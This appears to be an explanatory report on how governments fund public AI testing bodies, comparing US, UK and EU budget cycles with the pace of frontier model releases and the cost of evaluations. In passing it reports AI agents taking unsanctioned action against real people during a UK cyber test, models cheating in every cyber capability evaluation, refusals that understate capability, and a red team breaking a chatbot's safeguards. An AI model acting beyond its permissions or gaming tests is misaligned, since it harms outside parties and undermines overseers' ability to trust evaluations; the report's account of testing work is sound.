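# Annual budgets and the pace of AI: how governments fund public AI testing bodies

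## How governments fund AI testing bodies

A public AI testing body is a government organization that examines advanced AI models, often before release, and reports its findings to officials and the developers. Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability when they are released. Staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluation might measure how far a model gets in breaking into a practice computer network. Britain and the United States set up the first such bodies in late 2023, and other governments followed. Most of these bodies depend on funding that a legislature or ministry sets each year, while new frontier models arrive every few weeks. The yearly budget is therefore an obvious possible cause when a test comes late or never happens.

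Staff are the first cost, and they are hard to recruit because people who can do this work can usually earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing. Testers also need computing power to put a model through thousands of long runs, and secure rooms and networks because an unreleased model or a finding about weapons cannot be kept on an ordinary office system. Testing bodies buy in what they lack through contracts and grants to universities, security firms and nonprofit labs. An uncertain budget disrupts permanent hiring more than small contracts. A manager can sign a small contract within weeks of the money arriving, but a permanent post means committing to years of salary, and few managers will do that with funding that runs out in ten weeks.

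### The US center and the UK institute

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates to November 2023. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence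 (CAISSI)* page lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. The center also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce formed earlier that year, and renamed it in February 2025. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million per financial year, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its staff test leading models before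 and after launch, and they release some of their testing software for free. The institute also advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", which the US center could not easily claim to have.

### The American cycle

The US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. An authorization is a law that creates a program and may name a sum for it, but provides no money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 named sums for NIST up to fiscal 2027, and NIST has had to wait each year to see how much of them Congress would provide. An appropriation, such as the act that funded NIST for fiscal 2026, is a law that lets an agency commit federal money, usually for one fiscal year. Turning a plan into usable money takes seven steps.

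1. Agency request. NIST staff draft a request and send it to the Commerce Department, which fits it to the secretary's priorities.
2. Budget office review. The Commerce Department passes the request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, whose staff revise it to match the president's priorities.
3. President's budget. The president sends Congress a proposal for the whole government. It binds nobody. The fiscal 2027 proposal came out in April 2026.
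4. House and Senate bills. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber writes its own versions of 12 spending bills, and NIST's money sits in the one for commerce, justice and science. The budget tracker fedbudgetguy, in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, records that a House subcommittee approved the fiscal 2027 bill on April 30, 2026 and the full committee on May 13, by 32 votes to 28.
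5. Enactment. The two chambers agree on one text and the president signs it.
6. Apportionment. OMB releases the money in portions, by quarter or by project, and agency staff may not lawfully commit more than OMB has released.
7. Spending plan. The agency sets out how it will divide each account among its programs.

The paragraph of the fiscal 2026 law that funds NIST's research account gives a single figure, $1,249,239,000, and does not mention the US AI testing center (Congressional Record, 2026). The actual budget for a small unit inside a large account is set out in documents issued alongside the law or after it.

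The cycles for different years also overlap. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 16, 2026 presentation by the heads of NIST's budget and policy offices (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows the process on a timeline slide. Congress was still working on fiscal 2027, but the slide already shows NIST's fiscal 2028 request going to the Commerce Department and then to OMB. It also shows the executive branch reviewing the fiscal 2026 spending plan. An official who chose a figure for fiscal 2028 that June was therefore guessing at needs between October 2027 and September 2028, about 15 to 27 months ahead. Guessing that far ahead is hard for a body that tests products with a life of a few months, though the official only has to estimate a total and need not name the models. But the long lead time rules out a quick response to a jump in the amount or cost of testing.

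### What happens when Congress is late

Congress rarely finishes its annual spending bills by October 1. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, generally at last year's rate and without new activities. The current one is typical. On September 1, 2026, none of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 had cleared Congress (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Trump signed the stopgap the next day (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*).

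Section 101 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) continues funding at the fiscal 2026 rate. Section 104 forbids agencies to start or resume any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. Section 106 ends the arrangement on December 11, 2026 unless a full-year law is enacted sooner, and section 110 requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* classes all four as standard provisions.

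The ban on new work in section 104 probably harms a testing body less than the funding rate in section 101, at least if the body expects to grow. The US center had money for evaluating models in fiscal 2026, so evaluating a newly released model is most naturally a continuation of that work, and the ban would apply only to a new line of work. The administration asked for $28.0 million for the center in fiscal 2027, compared with $11.0 million the year before, and under a stopgap the center has to wait for the increase.

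Congress can get around this by writing an exception, called an anomaly, into a continuing resolution for a program that cannot wait. Anomalies in the current stopgap let the Census Bureau spend faster to prepare for the 2030 census and protect the launch schedule of a new series of weather satellites at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department like both of those agencies, got no anomaly. This suggests that NIST was a lower priority, since Congress can speed up a single program within a stopgap when someone with influence asks for it.

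If Congress passes neither a full-year law nor a stopgap, the government shuts down, and agencies must halt activities that have lost funding unless another law allows them to continue. The longest shutdown began on October 1, 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for members of Congress, counts 42 days without appropriations, through November 11. (Press counts of 43 include the day of the signing.) NIST then operated on a stopgap until its full-year law was enacted. Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) page shows that a member introduced the bill on January 6, 2026, and that it became law 17 days later, on January 23. By then, 114 days of fiscal 2026 had passed, 42 with no appropriation and 72 on a stopgap.

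That law shielded NIST for the rest of the fiscal year. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) notes that a lapse on December 11 would be the third of 2026, but the first two affected agencies whose funding bills were still unfinished. This time NIST has no such protection. Another stopgap is the most likely outcome, and the White House has reportedly suggested one that lasts until March 31, which would leave NIST without a settled budget for the first half of fiscal 2027.

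### Frequency, lateness and expiry

Annual funding raises three separate issues: how often a government sets the amount, how late it decides, and when the money expires. Critics usually treat these as one issue, but they cause different problems and need different solutions.

Congress sets NIST's research account once a year, so a unit funded from it cannot promise much to recruits or suppliers. The yearly figure is somewhat flexible, though. The fiscal 2026 law lets the Commerce Department move up to 5 percent of one appropriation into another, as long as the receiving account grows by no more than 10 percent. NIST has more freedom to move money within a single account, subject to notice to the committees. The center's $11.0 million was about 1.3 percent of the $843.9 million that Gates and Szakal show for NIST's laboratory programs that year, so NIST could have doubled the center's budget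 by cutting everything else in those programs by a little over 1 percent. A two-year budget would not settle whether NIST's leaders would want to do that, because the choice depends on their priorities.

Voting on budgets less often would prevent delays like the 114-day one only in the years without a vote. The more direct remedy is an advance appropriation, which is money voted now that becomes available in a later fiscal year. Congress funds most medical care for veterans this way, a year ahead, so hospitals can keep treating patients even when that year's budget is late.

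By default, US law requires an agency to commit its money within the fiscal year or lose the use of it, which leads to a rush to sign contracts in September. Congress can extend or remove the deadline by adding a few words to the appropriation. In the fiscal 2026 law, the Commerce Department's $92.5 million management account has no extension, so any money officials had not committed by September 30, 2026 expired. NOAA's main operating account runs a year longer, to September 30, 2027. NIST's research account is "to remain available until expended", which makes it no-year money, with no deadline for committing it.

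The US center draws on that account, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. Expiring funds are therefore not the center's problem. If a contract for computing time slips from September to November, the money is still available, so a proposal to give the center two-year or no-year funds would offer it something it already has.

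Congress can still cancel no-year money after appropriating it, by passing a law called a rescission. A balance that sits unspent for years is especially easy to cancel. The September 2026 stopgap rescinded $4,258,174.91 that Congress had provided to a no-year housing account before fiscal 2020.

A hiring freeze is an order that stops an agency from filling posts. It falls outside all three headings because an agency can have its full appropriation, on time and with no expiry date, and still be unable to hire testers. Trump imposed one on January 20, 2025, barring federal agencies from filling most vacant civilian posts.

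### Britain and the European Union

Britain sets budgets separately from the yearly vote on spending. In a spending review, the Treasury and the ministers in charge of each department agree budgets for several years at once. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to the financial year 2028–29 and capital budgets, which pay for things like buildings and computers, up to 2029–30. The science department then decides how much of its budget goes to the UK institute.

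Parliament still votes on spending every year. The financial year starts on April 1, and the House of Commons approves each department's spending in documents called Estimates, usually by July. To cover the gap, it votes part of the money before the year begins. These votes are more predictable than American ones because the government normally commands a majority, and the Commons has not rejected an Estimate in about a century. A British official can treat the spending review figure as close to firm, though the Treasury can reopen it, and a department short of money can cut one of its own directorates without asking Parliament. British rules on unspent money are stricter than American ones. Money unspent on March 31 goes back to the Treasury, apart from limited amounts that a department has arranged in advance to carry over. So the UK institute, despite its multi-year settlement, faces a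 year-end deadline that the US center does not.

The European Union plans even further ahead, with a multiannual financial framework that sets spending ceilings for seven years, currently 2021 to 2027. The framework needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament. Within those ceilings, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt a budget for each calendar year from a draft by the European Commission. If they miss the January 1 deadline, the Commission can automatically spend up to roughly a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. US law has no general rule of this kind, so a late budget can close American agencies but not European ones.

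Long budget plans can also become outdated. The EU adopted its current budget framework in December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments revised the spending ceilings in 2024, mainly to pay for aid to Ukraine and for migration. When the Commission set up its AI Office that year to oversee general-purpose AI models, it had to find the money in a plan drawn up without such an office in mind.

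## How often new models arrive and what testing one takes

Developers decide when to release new models, so a testing body's budget has to cover a workload that nobody knows in advance. That workload depends on how many models need testing and how long each test takes.

### Frontier releases in 2026

The research organization Epoch AI runs a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch's data include 58 models released between January 1 and August 13, 2026, about one every four days. Many are small or cheap versions that no government would need to test in depth. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta account for 26 launches, if same-day releases by one company count as one.

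A stricter count includes only launches in which a model came within five points of the highest score at the time. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. Twelve launches qualify, or one every 19 days on average. The table shows the highest-scoring model from each launch.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
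| February 5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| February 17 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 |
| February 17 | xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 |
| February 19 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| April 16 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 |
| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| May 28 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
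| July 9 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 |
| July 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 |

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, missed it in July by less than a fifth of a point, far less than the index's margin of error. Epoch's data also leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the public. At least three more launches came after the data end. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Akshay E's *Too dangerous for public*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. That makes at least 16 frontier launches in a little over 11 months.

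The launches also come in bunches. Five of the 12 in the table fell between February 5 and February 19. If every developer had given testers the four weeks before its launch, all five tests would have overlapped in late January and early February. A body with a fixed staff has to employ enough testers for peaks like that or leave some models out. Setting its budget more often would not help much, because recruiting a tester takes longer than the two weeks the peak lasted.

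### The rate of progress

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before then. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimated both rates by fitting straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release, 13 of them in the recent period.

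Extending the recent trend gives a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Epoch's November 11 newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169. A faster trend would produce a jump to the top of the interval, but the old trend would occasionally produce one too.

Even the old rate of 14 points a year is hard to budget for. At that rate, the frontier would rise by 18 to 32 points over the 15 to 27 months that NIST's officials had to plan ahead for fiscal 2028. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

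### From access to report

A test of an unreleased model starts with an access agreement. The UK institute (AISI) has no power to demand a model, so it depends on voluntary arrangements. Its publications list includes a September 2025 account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft. AISI needs several partners because the leading lab changes often. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one lab to another.

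The depth of access also varies. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Yet developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Testers need no agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they usually have to wait for the release.

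Developers also decide how many days testers get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles access windows from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. In early 2024, Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window among recent models. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The UK institute's best-documented recent test, of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, was much shorter, running from November 10 to 13, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

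A short testing window matters most when testers need to develop new experiments. According to miclchen, the private evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo does not wait for a legislature to vote on its budget each year, so the timing of public budgets cannot explain why it gave no formal assessment.

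Testers therefore have to build most of their tasks before they know which model they will test. For cyberattacks, the most demanding kind of task is a cyber range. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its defenses, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

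Building a test includes protecting everyone outside it. During a routine cyber test at the UK institute in 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute published details of security changes to its evaluations on October 1.

Next, the testers run the agents. In each Zero Energy run, the model started on a computer loaded with hacking tools and connected to the network, but without a login. It had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs at that length would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, so the institute must have run several at once to fit them into its four-day test. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours. Using more computers to run tests in parallel can partly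 make up for a short testing window, but it doesn't shorten each run.

Staff then have to check what the agents did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text. The reviewers found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a model look weaker than it is. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than six months to read them all, so the institute has built software to search and summarize them. Staff still have to check for cheating, which the institute reported in July 2026 had occurred in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

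In the last step, testers report their findings. They tell the developer about problems first so that the company can fix them, and they share some findings only with certain government agencies. This can be quick, as when the institute published its Mythos Preview findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Some tests also need far less preparation than a cyber range. The Star reports that the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

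### What a test costs

The median Zero Energy run cost $168 in model usage with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. A thousand runs at $168 would use under 0.2% of the UK institute's £66 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $11.0 million that the US center had for fiscal 2026.

The range took five months to design, build and secure. Most staff at the institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. One engineer at that salary would cost about £60,000 over five months, some 40 times the price of 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The range certainly cost more than that, since the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Being unable to hire or keep such people will therefore hurt a testing body more than a delay in paying for computing.

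The $168 figure could mislead someone planning a budget, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. A run can end once the model succeeds, while a failing agent may continue until it has used up its allowance. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the limit on computing changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A body that sets low limits to save money may therefore report that models are weaker, and improving more slowly, than they really are.

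### Stopping a test early

Evaluators can save computing without lowering the limit on each run by doing fewer runs. They usually decide in advance how many times a model will attempt each task, even though some results become clear much sooner than others. Suppose a model attempts a single pass-or-fail task, and evaluators have no prior view of its success rate. If it passes all of its first 20 attempts, a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true rate) runs from about 84% to almost 100%, a width of 16 percentage points. If it passes half the time, reaching the same width takes nearly 150 attempts.

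The UK institute's free tool optstop uses this difference. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the software tracks credible intervals for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops testing a task or group once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise continues to the planned total. Stopping early is risky when a model succeeds very rarely, because the purpose of the test may be to detect even one success at a dangerous task. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

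In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch presents the tool optstop as a way to concentrate attempts where uncertainty remains high. In trials across three types of scoring and three levels of performance, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the score estimates. The trials used public benchmarks, such as sets of math problems, which evaluators can repeat many times. Tests on a cyber range have fewer runs to cut. Dropping half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have saved about $1,000, but it would not have shortened the five months spent building the range.

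### How fast tests wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing the strongest models once all of them pass it. The UK institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026). The newer version also completed a second range, an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

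The institute responded with harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the hardest one in every completed run, 11 for the first and 12 for the second. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9, never solved it. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after that release, on September 3. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

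Zorz reports that an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which may explain part of the fall. The range also had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. A corrected and actively defended version might last longer. Testers can still use the current one to rank weaker models and to compare strong ones by speed and cost.

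Test builders have to aim well ahead of the models they know. In five months, the frontier rises by about 6 points on Epoch's index. The change may be greater in cybersecurity. The institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capability from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to gentic.news. At that pace, the tasks a model can handle more than double in length while the institute builds a range like Zero Energy. A testing body therefore needs people building new tests all the time, even when no new model is waiting.

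### Published evaluations and release dates

The table below lists published US and UK evaluations alongside the models' release dates, which come mainly from Epoch. It includes models whose first published results can be dated to within about a week.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Publication | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | UK and US | November 19, 2024 | 28 |
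| o1 | December 5, 2024 | UK and US | December 18, 2024 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK | November 26, 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (announced) | UK | April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | UK | April 28 to May 5, 2026 | 5 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | US | May 1, 2026 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | UK and US | July 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | UK | September 28, 2026 | 25 |
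| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | UK | December 1, 2026 | About 14 |

The US center's reports in 2026 concentrated on Chinese open-weight models. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) dates the center's DeepSeek report to May 1, a week after the model's release. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI, as the US center was then called, used some benchmarks that are not public and found a gap of about eight months. The center also published a 21-page assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, before it halted publication.

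Such a record gives the latest possible date for each test. It shows that both governments have sometimes produced results within about a week of a model's release. The two joint reports from 2024 came out while US agencies were running on a stopgap budget, called a continuing resolution, so this kind of budget does not by itself prevent testing.

The number of days between a model's release and its test report is a poor measure of how long testing took. The UK and US institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release but published their report four weeks after it. A quick report may also cover less. CAISI and the UK institute ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host the model.

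Missing reports are even harder to interpret. Of the 12 launches in the first table, only GPT-5.5 is named in a title or summary on AISI's publications list up to October 26, 2026. The institute may still have tested the other 11. Google DeepMind gave it Gemini 3 before release, and the list has no report on that model either. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page records a question from January about whether other developers had done the same. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". To find out whether late funding delays tests, a researcher would need the dates on which testers received each model and delivered their findings, which governments seldom publish.

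## The US center's money, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted full-year funding for fiscal 2027, and the US center is running on a stopgap that expires on December 11. The stopgap funds the center at the fiscal 2026 rate, about $11.0 million a year. Few people in Congress expect a full-year law this month. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said in November that colleagues were discussing another stopgap into February or March and that he had heard nobody talk about finishing the full-year bills. Trapnell reports that some Democrats want the next stopgap to end in February, while the White House wants it to last until the end of March. The administration also wants it to include extra money for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield, wildfire suppression and other items.

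### The sum for each year

The center has never begun a fiscal year with that year's budget in place. The full-year law came 160 days after October 1 for fiscal 2024, 165 days for fiscal 2025, and 114 days for fiscal 2026. The table lists the center's amounts beside the total for NIST's laboratory programs, from which NIST pays for the center. The laboratory figures come from Gates and Szakal.

| Fiscal year | Full-year law | NIST laboratory programs | The center |
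|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | March 9, 2024 | $857.2 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | March 15, 2025 | $857.2 million | No separate figure |
| 2026 | January 23, 2026 | $843.9 million | Up to $10 million ($11.0 million by NIST's count) |
| 2027 (request) | None yet | $729.2 million | $28.0 million |

The Commerce Department named the first director of the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, in February 2024. The first money, $10 million, came in March. Until then, NIST had to start the institute with staff and funds it already had for other AI work. The amount appeared in the law's explanatory statement, where the appropriations committees set out how they want an agency to divide a lump sum. Such statements are not law, but agencies nearly always follow them because the same committees will decide their money the next year.

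For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration asked for just under $50 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute. Congress did not finish the spending bills before the 2024 election, and in March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the whole year. That law removed the previous year's earmarks, which are sums for local projects that individual members of Congress request. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the reductions in the commerce, justice and science accounts to this removal. NIST's laboratory programs stayed at $857.2 million. The resolution came without the usual explanatory statement, so NIST's leaders could choose how much of that total to give the center.

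This is probably the clearest case in which a late budget deprived the center of an increase. A law passed by October 2024 would have gone to a president who wanted the institute to grow. By March 2025 that president had left office, and his successor's officials had shown little interest in AI safety. But nobody can tell whether Congress would have granted the money on time, and it had all summer to do so.

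Under the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand its AI efforts through the center. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the center $4 million and still followed the statement, provided it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. Gates and Szakal put the center's actual figure at $11.0 million. They do not explain the extra $1 million, but NIST may be counting some staff or overhead that the committees did not.

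The final law raised NIST's research account by $392 million over the year before, but earmarks account for all of the rise. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the bill as a rejection of the administration's plan to cut $150 million from NIST's research. Without the earmarks, the laboratory programs lost $13.25 million, and Gates and Szakal planned to spread that cut across the areas that NIST had not marked for protection. In the same law, Congress gave NIST $405.3 million for earmarked research projects and $257.9 million for earmarked construction elsewhere, a total of $663.2 million, or about 60 times the center's budget.

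### The 2027 request and the two chambers

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise the center's budget by $17.0 million, or 155 percent. According to Gates and Szakal, the center would use the money to expand its testing of commercial and Chinese models and to assess AI progress.

The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by $114.7 million. If the center grew as planned, the rest of those programs would have to shrink by about 16 percent, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million. NIST's managers would be expanding the center while dismantling parts of the other lab programs, which may be hard to do quickly or with much goodwill.

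The bill the House committee approved in May would provide $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats describe as $119 million below fiscal 2026. The total is only $3.8 million less than the administration requested, so NIST could still give the center its $28.0 million if it kept to its own plan. The House would add $274.6 million in earmarks to the research account.

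The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on November 12, six months after the House committee voted and 29 days before the stopgap was due to expire. Senate appropriators have been friendlier to science than the House. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that they propose modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, quantum information science, and weather and climate research among the fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other agencies. This general support does not commit NIST to spending a specific amount on the center. The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and the final explanatory statement will matter more to the center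 than either chamber's first draft.

### The fiscal 2026 cycle beside the releases

The table lists the steps in NIST's funding over the full fiscal 2026 budget cycle, alongside the main frontier AI launches by American developers in the same months. The committee dates come from fedbudgetguy, the Congressional Research Service and the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025).

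| Period | NIST's fiscal 2026 money | Main frontier launches |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | White House publishes its detailed request on May 30 | Claude Opus 4 (May 22) |
| July 2025 | House subcommittee approves its bill on July 15; Senate committee reports its own on July 17 | Grok 4 (July 9) |
| August and September 2025 | House committee files its report on September 12 | GPT-5 (August 7), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29) |
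| October 1 to November 11, 2025 | Shutdown | None |
| November 12, 2025 to January 22, 2026 | Stopgap at the 2025 rate | GPT-5.1 (November 12), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24), GPT-5.2 (December 11) |
| January 23 to March 27, 2026 | Full-year law in force; spending plan under review | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro |
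| March 28 to June 16, 2026 | Spending plan still under review | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 |
| June 17 to September 30, 2026 | Last months of the fiscal year | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra |

The White House published the budget request ten weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the fiscal year it covered ended four weeks after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra.

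Four of the launches in the table came during the shutdown and the stopgap. Ten more came between the signing of the law and June 16, when Gates and Szakal's timeline showed the spending plan still under executive branch review, as it had on March 27. If the June slide was up to date, NIST had no final plan for dividing its money until at least 144 days after the law was signed, when more than two-thirds of the fiscal year had passed. By that timeline, the executive branch took longer over the plan than Congress had been late with the law, though critics of annual budgets talk mostly about Congress.

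It is harder to tell what the review delayed. An agency can usually keep paying its staff and existing contracts while officials review a spending plan, and the center published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation on May 1, during the review. New commitments are more likely to be delayed, because a manager who does not know whether the center will receive the full $11.0 million has good reason to put off a new hire. Greater use of advance appropriations would not solve this problem, since officials would still have to approve a plan for spending the money.

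### What the 2025 shutdown did

On September 30, 2025, the last day of fiscal 2025, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The shutdown began the next morning. Under the Commerce Department's plan for a lapse in funding, NIST stopped most of its research and most updates to its website. The plan lists staff numbers by agency, not by smaller unit, so it does not show how many of the center's staff kept working.

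Some testers may have been able to keep working, because NIST's research account is no-year money and NIST could have paid them from any uncommitted funds left from earlier years. This would have depended on how much was left and what else NIST's leaders wanted to protect.

Federal law guarantees back pay to staff sent home in a shutdown, so a center employee would have gone without pay for some weeks and then received it. The government would have paid for that time without getting any testing from it. The center's budget of $11.0 million a year comes to about $1.3 million over 42 days, and salaries would be a large part of that. Contractors have no such guarantee. A small security firm told to stop federal work may move its specialists to another client and be unable to get them back in November.

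The shutdown's effect on tests depends on when developers were offering access, and testing before release happens in the weeks before a launch. None of the main frontier launches fell within the 42 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two days before the shutdown, and GPT-5.1 came out on the day it ended. If each developer had given outside testers access for the four weeks before its launch, however, the shutdown would have covered all 28 days for GPT-5.1, 22 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5.

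The UK institute published results on Claude Opus 4.5 two days after its release, with no American co-author. This is weak evidence that the shutdown kept the US center out, because the UK institute also published alone on GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, when the US center had a full-year appropriation. The center may have tested either model without publishing.

A shutdown is therefore the only kind of budget failure that could by itself have made the center miss the chance to test a model. Existing testers can keep working when a budget increase is late, but a shutdown bars staff from working. Four weeks of access can then pass without any testing, and the developer has no duty to wait.

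### Stopgap arithmetic for fiscal 2027

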